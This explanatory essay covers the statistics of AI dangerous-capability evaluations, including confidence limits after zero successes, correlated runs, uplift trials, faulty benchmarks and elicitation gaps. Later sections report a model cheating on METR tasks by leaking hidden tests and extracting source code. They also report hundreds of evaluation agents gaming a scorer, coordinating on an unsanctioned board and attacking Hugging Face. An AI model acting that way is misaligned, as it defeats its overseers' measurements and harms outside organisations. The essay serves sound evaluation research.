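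The error bar that most researchers learn first is useless here. Its standard error is the square root of s(1 − s)/n, where s is the observed score, so a score of zero gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that fifty failures leave no uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, find that error bars of this type are usually far too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. They recommend other methods, including Bayesian ones, but the choice of prior belief matters when there are no successes. For fifty failures, a prior that treats every rate as equally likely puts the 95% limit at 5.7%, while the Jeffreys prior, another common "uninformative" choice, puts it below 4%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) recommends using real prior information instead, which for an AI model might include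 the scores of its predecessors. That is sensible if the evaluator is disinterested, but a developer that wants to release its model has an incentive to choose a favourable prior. The exact limit does not require a prior.

The limit is also easy to misuse. If one model fails all 50 of its tasks and another fails all 299, their limits are 5.8% and 1.0%, but the difference reflects only how much testing each received. If an attack has three stages, multiplying the three upper limits gives an overall limit more pessimistic than a 95% limit should be. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes this problem for medical risks.

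### What happens when an attacker tries again

These limits are rates per attempt, and an attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. At a rate of 1%, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance. Whether 1% is a low rate therefore depends on how many attempts an attacker can make and whether a failed attempt has consequences, such as alerting the target.

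A developer might want 95% confidence that an attacker with N attempts has no more than a 5% chance of succeeding. Combining the two formulas shows that the testers need about 58 × N failures and no successes. For an attacker with a hundred attempts, that is more than 5,800 failures. Few evaluations of hard tasks could be that large, so the developer will probably need another argument, for instance that it would notice and block someone who kept trying.

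This calculation assumes that attempts are independent. Suppose instead that the model can always break into one target in a hundred and never into the other ninety-nine. Its average success rate is still 1%, but someone who attacks a single target a hundred times has only a 1% chance of getting in, because retrying doesn't help. Someone who attacks a hundred targets chosen at random still has a 63% chance. To distinguish this model from one with a 1% chance on every target, testers have to run the same task several times.

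### Ten tasks run five times

Suppose the fifty attempts were ten tasks with five runs each. If the model lacks a technique that one task requires, it will probably fail all five runs of that task, so the last four add little evidence to the first.

Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. At ρ = 0 the runs are independent, and at ρ = 1 every run of a task has the same result. With m runs per task, the number of independent trials that the data are worth is approximately

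total runs / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

For ten tasks, five runs each and ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size is 50/3, or about 17. This raises the upper limit from 5.8% to about 16%. The conversion is approximate because the exact limit depends on how the tasks vary in difficulty, but the upper limit is now close to the 20% threshold instead of comfortably below it.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for AI agents. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran models up to 64 times per question on two ordinary benchmarks. They found correlations between 0.30 and 0.77 on GAIA, which requires reasoning and tool use, and between about 0.50 and 0.71 on FRAMES, which requires finding and combining facts from several documents. Over the GAIA range, the limit for ten tasks with five runs each rises from 12% to 22%, so at the upper end the testers could no longer exclude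 a rate of 20%. They also could not estimate ρ from their own results, because all fifty runs failed, leaving no variation to divide between and within tasks. They would have to take a value from other tasks and assume that it applies to theirs.

Tasks can also resemble one another. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examined a reading-comprehension benchmark that asks many questions about each passage. Accounting for this grouping roughly tripled the standard error, so the benchmark provided about as much information as one with a ninth as many questions, all independent. Ten hacking tasks built around the same type of software flaw could likewise provide less information than ten independent tasks.

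For a fixed number of runs, testers therefore learn more about average ability from new tasks than from repeats. Mustahsan and colleagues write the variance of the average score as

σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT)

where n is the number of tasks, T the runs per task, σ_b² the variance between tasks and σ_w² the variance between runs of the same task. Repeats shrink only the second term. If the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them, spreading 400 runs over 100 tasks instead of 10 cuts the standard error by 68%. The mistake is easy to make all the same, and elsewhere in their paper Mustahsan and colleagues print a formula for the standard error that treats every run as independent. Repeats are still the way to find out whether an attacker gains anything by retrying, so a good test needs some of both.

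### Presuming danger until the data reject it

A significance test starts from a presumption, called the null hypothesis, and rejects it only when the data would be very unlikely if it were true. Testers who follow the usual scientific habit presume that the model is below the threshold. With fifty tasks and a threshold of 20%, they could reject this presumption at the 5% level only if the model solved at least 16 tasks. A model with a true success rate of 30% would solve fewer than 16 tasks 57% of the time, so the test would usually fail to detect that it is above the threshold.

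*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi for the 2026 ICML conference on machine learning, reverses the presumption. The evaluator has to reject the hypothesis that the model's true success rate is at or above the threshold. This expresses in statistical terms the shift in the burden of proof that precautionary critics defend on ethical grounds. With the same fifty tasks, the evaluator can reject the hypothesis only if the model solves no more than five.

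| Tasks solved out of 50 | If testers presume it is safe | If testers presume it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | Passes | Passes |
| 6 to 15 | Passes | Fails |
| 16 or more | Fails | Fails |

If the model succeeds between 6 and 15 times, the data are compatible with a success rate on either side of the threshold, so the verdict depends entirely on which side the rate was presumed to be on before testing.

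Reversing the presumption makes some harmless models fail. A test's power is its chance of reaching the right conclusion when the presumption is false, which here is its chance of clearing a model that is below the threshold. A model with a true rate of 10%, half the threshold, has a 62% chance of passing with fifty tasks and about a 99% chance with 200. A developer that thinks the reversed test is too harsh can therefore make it fairer by running more trials, whereas under the usual presumption, running fewer trials makes a dangerous model more likely to pass.

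At a threshold of 1%, a test of fifty tasks has no power, because even zero successes cannot rule out success rates up to 5.8%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting the absence of a capability were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. The models may well have been harmless, but there were too few trials to show it. A developer could dispute the threshold inferred from its claim, but it would almost certainly have to name the rate it had in mind, which would make the claim easier to check.

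Testers can use fewer trials by deciding after each one whether to continue. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adapt the sequential probability ratio test, which keeps a running score of how much better the results fit a harmless model than a dangerous one. Suppose a dangerous model succeeds in 20% of trials and a harmless one in 5%, and the testers accept a 5% chance of clearing the dangerous model and a 20% chance of not clearing the harmless one. Each failure multiplies the score by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, and each success multiplies it by 0.05/0.20, or 0.25. The testers clear the model if the score reaches 0.80/0.05, or 16, and stop without clearing it if the score falls to 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21.

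Seventeen failures in a row are enough to reach the sequential test's threshold of 16, while a fixed-length test with the same error rates needs 30 tasks. One success cancels about eight failures. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that sequential testing reduces the average number of tasks by up to 40% when the capability is absent.

The testers must choose the stopping rule in advance. If they run an ordinary statistical test, check the result every ten tasks and stop as soon as it is favourable, they give a dangerous model several chances to pass. Other statistical tests are designed to allow constant checking, and *Supermartingales for one-sided tests* (2026) proves that one common family of them keeps its error rate when the question is one-sided, as it is here. For ordinary benchmarks, *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends the simpler scheme of sampling until the interval around the score is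 as narrow as the evaluator specified beforehand.

### Several capabilities at once

Developers usually test for more than one danger. If they run ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a model with none of the ten capabilities has about a 40% chance of setting off at least one. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so each test may have at most a 0.5% chance of a false alarm.

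Researchers give different but compatible advice on correcting for multiple tests in dangerous-capability evaluations. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi provide Bonferroni corrections and a refinement called the Simes procedure. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, warn that strict corrections can hide real risks, and want researchers to report corrected and uncorrected results together. The advice is compatible because it concerns tests with opposite presumptions. Vaccaro and colleagues are discussing studies that look for uplift, which presume there is none, so a stricter significance level makes a real effect harder to detect. When the test presumes danger, a stricter level makes the danger harder to rule out. For example, ruling out a 1% success rate for each of ten capabilities takes 528 straight failures per capability with a Bonferroni correction, instead of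 299 without it.

A developer that releases a model only if it passes all ten tests may not need to correct for multiple testing. A model with one dangerous capability would still have to pass the test for that capability, and the chance of this is at most 5% however many other tests there are. The developer needs the correction only to claim 95% confidence in all ten limits together. Low statistical power is a larger problem. If each test clears a harmless model 80% of the time and the tests are independent, the model has only an 11% chance of passing all ten. A developer that tests for more dangers therefore needs more trials for each, or it will restrict most harmless models.

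### Why many evaluations still lack error bars

Most of this is standard statistics, yet many AI evaluations report a score without its uncertainty. *HiBayES* (2025) points out that a reader then cannot tell whether a model has truly reached a threshold or is only within the margin of error.

In *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025), an economist asked Gelman, a statistician, why developers don't report uncertainty. Gelman replied that he didn't know enough about the field to explain it and imagined that developers do report uncertainty in some settings. He advised repeating the work from different starting points, but cautioned that this gives only an approximate lower bound on one part of the uncertainty. Going further requires a model of how the data arose, for example one that specifies which tasks belong together.

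Ted Sanders, who works at OpenAI, replied in the comments that the company does measure error bars internally. He attributed their absence from publications partly to "bad historical convention and laziness" and partly to writing for a worldwide audience. He also pointed out that the sample size is hard to define. If one trained model gives ten answers to each of 150 questions on three topics, the sample size could be 1,500, 150, 3 or 1, depending on the claim being made. Using 150 is right for a claim about how this model would do on similar questions, but it doesn't measure how much a second training run would change the result.

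Hierarchical models handle such layers together. They estimate a success rate for each task but assume that tasks in the same group are similar, so the estimate for a task with few runs also uses results from the others. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares these models with simpler methods and finds that ignoring the layers gives biased estimates, which can make two models look different when they are not. The hierarchical estimates were the most stable on agent tasks, though AI evaluations still rarely use such methods. They help less after fifty failures and no successes, because the data then contain no information on how much the tasks differ, and the estimates depend heavily on the prior.

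Free software can now do most of the statistical calculations. *evalci* (2026) describes a package that computes standard errors for grouped questions and the number of items needed to detect a given difference. When correcting for multiple comparisons, the package counts every pair of models, including those a user might prefer not to report. Even so, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a similar package, still describes reporting no measure of uncertainty as part of the status quo. It also suggests, without testing this, that people given sound intervals might ignore them when making decisions.

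### A trial with 153 novices

The same arithmetic applies to human trials, which cost far more per data point. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. A randomly chosen half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked alone on tasks that modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The core steps were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus.

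Of the 77 people with AI help, 4 completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI help may therefore have cut the success rate by about three quarters, multiplied it by about 2.6, or had any effect in between.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The ratio of those rates, about 2.1, lies inside the interval they obtained, so the trial did not rule out the relative effect it was designed to detect. They calculate that, at the success rate observed in the internet group, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

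*Statistical Reliability of 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies* (2020) advises disregarding power calculations made after a study if they use the effect the study observed, because small studies produce erratic estimates of effects. Hong and colleagues avoided that mistake by taking only the baseline rate from the data and assuming the effect size.

To get more from the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a hierarchical Bayesian model to all five laboratory tasks, the other two being pipetting and measuring RNA. They estimated that AI help makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and a probability of about 86% that the effect is positive. (Both intervals end at 2.62 by coincidence.) This is the better estimate of a modest benefit, but they chose the analysis after seeing the low completion rates, and it generalises from only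 five tasks. Alternative models did give broadly similar pooled estimates.

Other results also suggest some uplift. Of the people with AI help, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of those without it, though this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The difference was significant among participants who attended nearly every session, but that was one of several comparisons and would not remain significant after a strict correction. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. These results give a developer deciding on safeguards reason to expect some uplift, even though the main result showed none.

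How reassuring the trial is depends on how much uplift would be dangerous. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect worth worrying about, and they want researchers to test whether the effect lies within limits fixed beforehand instead of reporting "no significant difference". By that standard, the trial is good evidence against a fivefold uplift for these novices and these models, since both intervals end well below 5, but it cannot exclude a doubling. By a standard calculation, detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% with the 95% power that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend would require at least 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

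The limits also apply only to conditions like those of the trial. The models dated from mid-2025, the participants had four hours of training in using them, and the laboratory was fully equipped. Hong and colleagues caution that their result may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk, and recruiting another thousand novices under the same conditions would not make it suitable.

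## Which errors in an evaluation would more trials not reveal?

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the evaluator turns an AI model's output in a test into a score, the score into a claim about what the model can do, and that claim into a conclusion about harm. More trials make the score more precise, but they do not test the assumptions behind any of these steps.

METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, had a 50% time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. It concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement on its predecessors, after considering the risks that a model might automate AI research or copy itself and spread out of control. METR also relied on an earlier judgement that small advances on a similar model were unlikely to create these risks, and on its belief that OpenAI had made no risk-critical changes to how it built the new one.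 Ten times as many test runs might have narrowed the range, but they would not have shown whether those judgements were right.

### From output to score

In June, METR (2026) found that its estimate for a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, depended mostly on a scoring rule. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model planted code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

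| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None reported |

Under the standard rule, the interval runs from 5 to 40 hours, an eightfold range. Counting cheating as success instead of failure multiplies the estimate by about 24 or more. The standard interval contains neither of the estimates from the other two rules, so a reader who saw only that interval would have had no hint of them. METR could have narrowed each interval by adding more tasks of the same kind, but the three rules would still have produced different estimates.

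Statistical error was also large. Dropping the runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the top of that interval is nearly 900 times the bottom.

Each rule for scoring runs in which the model cheated depends on an assumption about what it would have done otherwise. Counting cheating as failure understates the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly. Dropping the runs is fair only if the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on others of the same length. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, dropping the runs removes its likely failures and makes the estimate too high. Counting cheating as success treats an exploit as equivalent to the intended work, which is wrong for a test of software engineering but less clearly wrong for a test of hacking, where finding a way around the rules is much of the skill.

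All three rules also depend on evaluators detecting cheating, because undetected cheating counts as legitimate success. METR adds that the prompts and instruction wording can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might have found a different rate.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's highest threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgment on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Using a second kind of evidence was sensible, but the other benchmarks may also have had scoring problems, and the trend cannot rule out a sudden jump in capabilities.

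### Faults in the test

A scorer can also reject correct solutions or accept incorrect ones. If p is the model's true success rate, a the share of its correct solutions that the scorer rejects and b the share of its incorrect solutions that the scorer accepts, the expected score is

s = p × (1 − a) + (1 − p) × b

Suppose a model can solve 20% of a set of hacking tasks, which is the developer's threshold. If the scoring script rejects 30% of correct solutions and never accepts a wrong one, the expected score is 14%, however many tasks the testers use. After fifty straight failures, accounting for the same fault would raise the upper limit on the model's success rate from 5.8% to 8.3%. If the script rejected every correct solution, fifty failures would provide no upper limit.

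A figure of 30% is plausible, judging by three audits from 2026. The audited benchmarks test mathematics and programming rather than dangerous capabilities, but OpenAI uses coding scores in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, which sets the company's capability thresholds.

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist hours to solve. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, announced in May in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports a higher final count, with errors in 42% of problems, and its list of changes shows 135 corrected and 12 removed, leaving 338.

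Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all models scored higher on the corrected version and that their ranking stayed similar. The errors had therefore lowered scores overall, as happens when the answer key is wrong and a model gets no credit for the right answer. This would have mattered little to a reader who only wanted to know which model was best, but a developer comparing a score with a fixed threshold could have made the wrong decision.

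SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems taken from open-source projects, each with hidden tests that check the solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. Experienced engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests required a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned. In another, the description covered one bug while the tests checked for three. The 64 attempts showed that o3 struggled with these problems, but people had to read the tests to find the faults.

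The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited problems. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If none of these could be solved honestly and all the others were sound, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so their slow progress may have come partly from the benchmark rather than from limits on their ability. Because OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed and left out those it passed consistently, the audit was also likely to find mostly faults that lower scores and to miss weak tests that accept bad solutions.

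In a separate check, OpenAI found a fault that raises scores. Every leading model it checked could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem text, for some of the problems, which means the models had seen those problems in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning included a setting it remembered from the software's release notes. The hidden tests required that setting, but the problem description did not clearly ask for it.

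OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. A review by AI agents and a researcher identified 27.4% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as broken, and a review by engineers identified 34.1%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* attributes the problems to overly strict tests, vague or misleading instructions, and tests that check too little. Overly strict tests and poor instructions lower scores, while tests that check too little raise them. The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little, which were the main fault in 9.4% of tasks according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the agent review.

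Some models also copied solutions from the projects' histories, which raised their scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark for this reason.

The best model on SWE-bench Pro passed 80.3% of the tasks, which is more than the share that were sound, so it must have passed some broken ones. These made up at least 8% of all tasks by the lower count of faults and at least 14% by the higher. Faults that raise the score can partly offset faults that lower it, so the total can look plausible and give evaluators no reason to look for either kind. When an evaluation is used to argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability, faults that lower the score are the greater worry because they can make a capable model look safe.

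### From score to capability

Even a correct set of scores needs an analysis to turn it into a measure of ability. METR's time horizon comes from about 230 tasks, which take skilled people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. A model typically attempts each task eight times, and METR fits a curve to its success rates:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half.

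METR (2026) published *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* in March, after correcting a mistake in this calculation. The software had included a penalty that made every curve slightly too flat. Removing it cut the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. More attempts at the same tasks would have done little to expose the mistake, because the calculation uses each task's average success rate, which eight attempts are already enough to estimate roughly.

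The choice of curve had a larger effect. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had a measured horizon of 12 hours, the longest at the time. When METR altered the data so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell to 9 hours, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. The formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the fitted curve. A flatter curve also falls more slowly among the long tasks and reaches 50% at a longer task length. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it provides little data at that end to correct the curve.

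METR tried several other reasonable curves, which lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised some 80% horizons by up to 100%. It also tested how well each method predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. A method with the same slope for every model did best, but several others were about as good, so the data did not show which curve was right.

The task lengths are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. When nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, a researcher estimates its length, and 80% of those estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest recorded lengths are likely to be overestimates, which makes the best models look better than they are. A rough correction lowers those models' 50% time horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out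 a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

Most of these changes, made individually, kept the results within the published confidence intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction. METR considers task selection a more important source of uncertainty than the analysis. For example, leaving out the public tasks lowers the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on a handful of them. Sampling error here was therefore at least as large as most of the individual analysis errors, whereas for GPT-5.6 Sol the scoring rule mattered more.

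The analysis errors still matter because they mostly bias the estimate in the same direction and can add up. When the standard curve is fitted only to private tasks and corrected for noisy task lengths, the estimate for Opus 4.6 is about 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half the published figure. For a safety decision, an overestimate at least errs on the side of caution.

METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly resampling its own tasks and results. This shows how much the estimate depends on which of those tasks happened to be included, but not how a model would do on kinds of work that METR never included. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are contrived and unrealistic, and that METR relied on a very small, biased sample of its peers for its human comparison. It acknowledges that METR has been open about the lack of realism.

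The noise correction deals with scatter between individual times, so it would miss the error described in the complaint about the people METR timed. If those people all took 1.5 times as long as the professionals they are supposed to represent, every task length, and therefore every time horizon, would be 1.5 times as long as it should be. Timing more people of the same kind would not help.

People may also read too much into the result. In a January note published by METR (2026), a main contributor to the original time-horizon study warned that many people overstate how precise the measurements are. A time horizon expresses the difficulty of tasks in terms of human labour, and the note's author pointed out that it is not how long an AI can work independently. In its March analysis, METR called human time a very imperfect proxy for how hard a task is for an AI model.

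### Does the test measure the danger?

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A written driving exam can produce the same result every time someone takes it and still be a poor guide to how that person drives. Dangerous-capability evaluations have this problem because they use proxy tasks instead of the real ones.

A test that stands in for laboratory work can overstate the danger. An exam question on growing a virus tells the model what the problem is and usually has one correct answer. Someone in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it accurately, recognise bad advice and carry out good advice by hand. In the trial with 153 novices, access to leading AI models did not clearly improve their performance on the core laboratory tasks.

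A substitute task can also understate the danger. A capture-the-flag exercise usually tests the model alone for a limited time, but a real attacker can supply skills the model lacks, combine several tools and keep going for months. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that a low score on a substitute task is a cautious estimate of the danger, even if they got the best possible performance out of the model.

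Vaccaro and colleagues think most current safety tests stop too early to show how much a model would help someone cause harm. Red-teaming exercises typically end when the model produces something harmful, without checking whether a person could use it. They also rarely measure what the same person could have done with a search engine. In one of Google's evaluations, specialists judged whether its models could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but did not measure how much the answers would help anyone.

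An uplift study addresses this directly. Besides the usual groups with and without AI, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing the AI alone. They define the uplift ratio as

U = success rate with AI / success rate without AI

Suppose 5% of novices complete a task with ordinary tools and 20% complete it with the model, a fourfold increase. If the model alone completes the task 60% of the time, the novices are lowering its success rate, and people who learned to leave more of the work to it might do much better. If the model alone succeeds only 2% of the time, the gain comes from people and the model working together, and a test of the model alone would have missed most of it.

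The ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it leaves out the size of the risk. An increase from 0.1% to 0.5% and one from 10% to 50% both give a ratio of 5, but among a thousand people who try, the first adds 4 successes and the second adds 400. The ratio also becomes infinite if nobody succeeds without AI. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a sign that the model has given people an ability they lacked. This is correct only if the true unaided rate is zero. If 76 people all fail without AI, their true success rate could still be almost 4%, by the same calculation that evaluators use when a model fails every task.

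Even a large uplift study uses a harmless substitute for the real crime, and its volunteers are not determined criminals. Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking whether performance on the substitute predicts performance on other, similar tasks. They suggest, for example, requiring it to explain more than 25% of the variation in results on those tasks. This is better than assuming that the tasks are equivalent, but a substitute could pass with almost three quarters of the variation unexplained. Researchers would still have to extrapolate to the dangerous task itself, where they cannot check the prediction.

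Because human trials take months and new models appear much faster, Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest predicting uplift from benchmark scores. Researchers would fit an equation to the models that have had human trials and apply it to new ones, repeating the trials when the prediction crosses a warning level. This could save a lot of time, but faults in the benchmarks would carry over into the prediction. If newer models had memorised more of the answers, for instance, the equation would predict more uplift even if they helped people no more than before. It could also underestimate the uplift from a new model that explains things better to novices if none of the benchmarks measure that.

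### An outcome the test was not designed to record

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and a contractor from the research group Redwood Research, reports that the attack lasted several days and that the agents coordinated it on an unsanctioned message board.

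Early accounts put the number of attacking agents at one or two. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the investigation found roughly 700. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) explains that some of the test problems were impossible. The agents found ways to cheat and tried to get the automated scorer to accept the results. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of their efforts to learn how to exploit the test.

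The evaluation was meant to measure how well agents could solve cybersecurity problems. People had worried for years about losing control of AI systems, but a pass or fail on each problem could not show that hundreds of agents were cooperating or that they were attacking a company outside the test. Collecting more of these scores would not have revealed either fact.

The cooperation also undermines the statistics, because agents that share what they have learned do not produce independent results. If sharing created a correlation of 0.1 among the results of 1,200 agents, the usual correction implies that their runs would provide about as much information as ten independent runs. Adding more agents to the same message board would provide hardly any more.

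The investigators faced a similar uncertainty in their own work. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, because there was too much material to read by hand in the time available. They noticed no specific lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any. Running the same model over the messages again would not resolve that doubt, but having people or an unrelated model check a sample could reduce it.

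### Which errors an evaluator can bound

An evaluator can put limits on some of these errors without running a single new trial, by repeating the analysis under different assumptions.

| Source of error | What the evaluator can vary | What this leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Detected cheating | Count it as failure or as success | Cheating that nobody detected |
| Faulty test items | Correct or remove them and score again | Faults that reviewers missed |
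| Memorised answers | Compare public and private tasks | Private tasks that have leaked |
| Curves and task lengths | Fit other curves and simulate timing errors | Errors common to every version |
| Substitute tasks | Only an assumed link to the real task | Whether that link is correct |
| Unlisted dangers | Nothing | The danger itself |

Of these errors, the one from detected cheating can be bounded most firmly. Each of these runs would have either succeeded or failed if the model had worked honestly, so for a simple success rate, counting them all as failures and then all as successes gives the lowest and highest possible scores. With a fitted curve, these two results are a less exact guide to the range, but they still show how much the score depends on the scoring rule. If both results fall on the same side of the capability threshold, the evaluator doesn't need to settle how to count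 cheating. But with a hypothetical threshold of 40 hours, the outcome for GPT-5.6 Sol would depend on the scoring rule, because the model would be below the threshold under METR's standard rule and far above it if cheating counted as success.

Other curves give a looser range because METR could only try the ones it thought of, and all of them used the same task lengths. The true value could lie above the highest result or below the lowest. The results still show whether a conclusion depends on a choice that another competent analyst might have made differently.

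Repeating the analysis cannot show how well a substitute task predicts a real attack, because the test data contain no real attacks. An evaluator could assume that the test understates the danger by a factor of two, or ten, and check whether the decision changes, but the data cannot show which factor is right.

Evaluators cannot vary an assumption about a danger that nobody has listed. They can now monitor whether agents contact one another or reach systems outside the test, because the July incident made those outcomes easy to name. They can also review agents' actions for anything unexpected, including in runs with ordinary scores, but this only finds dangers that have already begun to appear.

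## How far can an evaluation understate what a model can do?

If testers give an AI model a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too little time, it may fail a hacking task that it could otherwise solve. A score is therefore a lower bound on the best performance anyone could get from the model, unless luck, cheating or faulty scoring has raised it. The difference between the score and that best performance is called the elicitation gap.

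Sampling error can raise or lower a score, so it tends to cancel out over many trials. An elicitation gap only lowers the score, and more trials with the same set-up do not reduce it.

When several teams test the same model, the highest score is a better estimate of what it can do than the average, provided each team ran a large test. If three teams with different tools get 12%, 15% and 24%, the average is 17%, but one team has already got 24%. In small tests, luck can inflate the highest score. If ten set-ups all have a true success rate of 10%, and testers try each on fifty fresh tasks, the best of the ten will score about 17% on average through luck alone. Testers can correct for this by running the winning set-up again on new tasks.

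### A formal model of missed dangers

Bova, Di Stefano and Han built a mathematical model of testing with this one-sided error in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024). They assume that a single scale can measure danger, that evaluators can order their tests along it by severity, and that no test gives a false alarm. The evaluators' estimate is the most severe level that any test detected.

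Each part of the scale has a detection rate, r, which is high where good tests are likely to reveal an ability the model has. If a model's true level is y and the threshold is y*, evaluators miss the crossing only if every test between y* and y fails to detect the danger. The probability of this is

P(miss) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from y* to y

If the detection rate is a constant k, this becomes exp(−k(y − y*)). The estimate then falls short of the true level by about 1/k on average. Better tests raise k, which shrinks the gap but never removes it.

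Bova and colleagues give an example in which the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5. If the detection rate is 0.5, evaluators have about an 8% chance of failing to detect that a model at level 10 has crossed the threshold. If the rate is 2, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. They then let the rate drop to 0.1 above level 6, as might happen if nobody had the resources to design harder tests. The chance of a miss rises to about 41% if the rate up to level 6 is 0.5, and to about 9% if it is 2. Tests well above the threshold matter because they provide further chances to catch a model that tests near the threshold missed. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing a testing budget between dangers close to the current estimate and more severe ones.

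The numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that detection rates are hard to infer from real evaluations. Their formula also assumes that the tests are independent. Like the reactor valves in Hansson's argument, the tests can all fail together, for instance if evaluators run them all with the same inadequate tools.

### Prompting and tools

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with one test harness and 99.9% with another on the same day. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. It does not test a dangerous capability, but the gap between the two results shows how much a harness can affect a model's score.

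ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The two headline scores came from different settings for how much the model reasons. At the highest setting, the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the other, which also cost less, at about $17,000 compared with $26,000.

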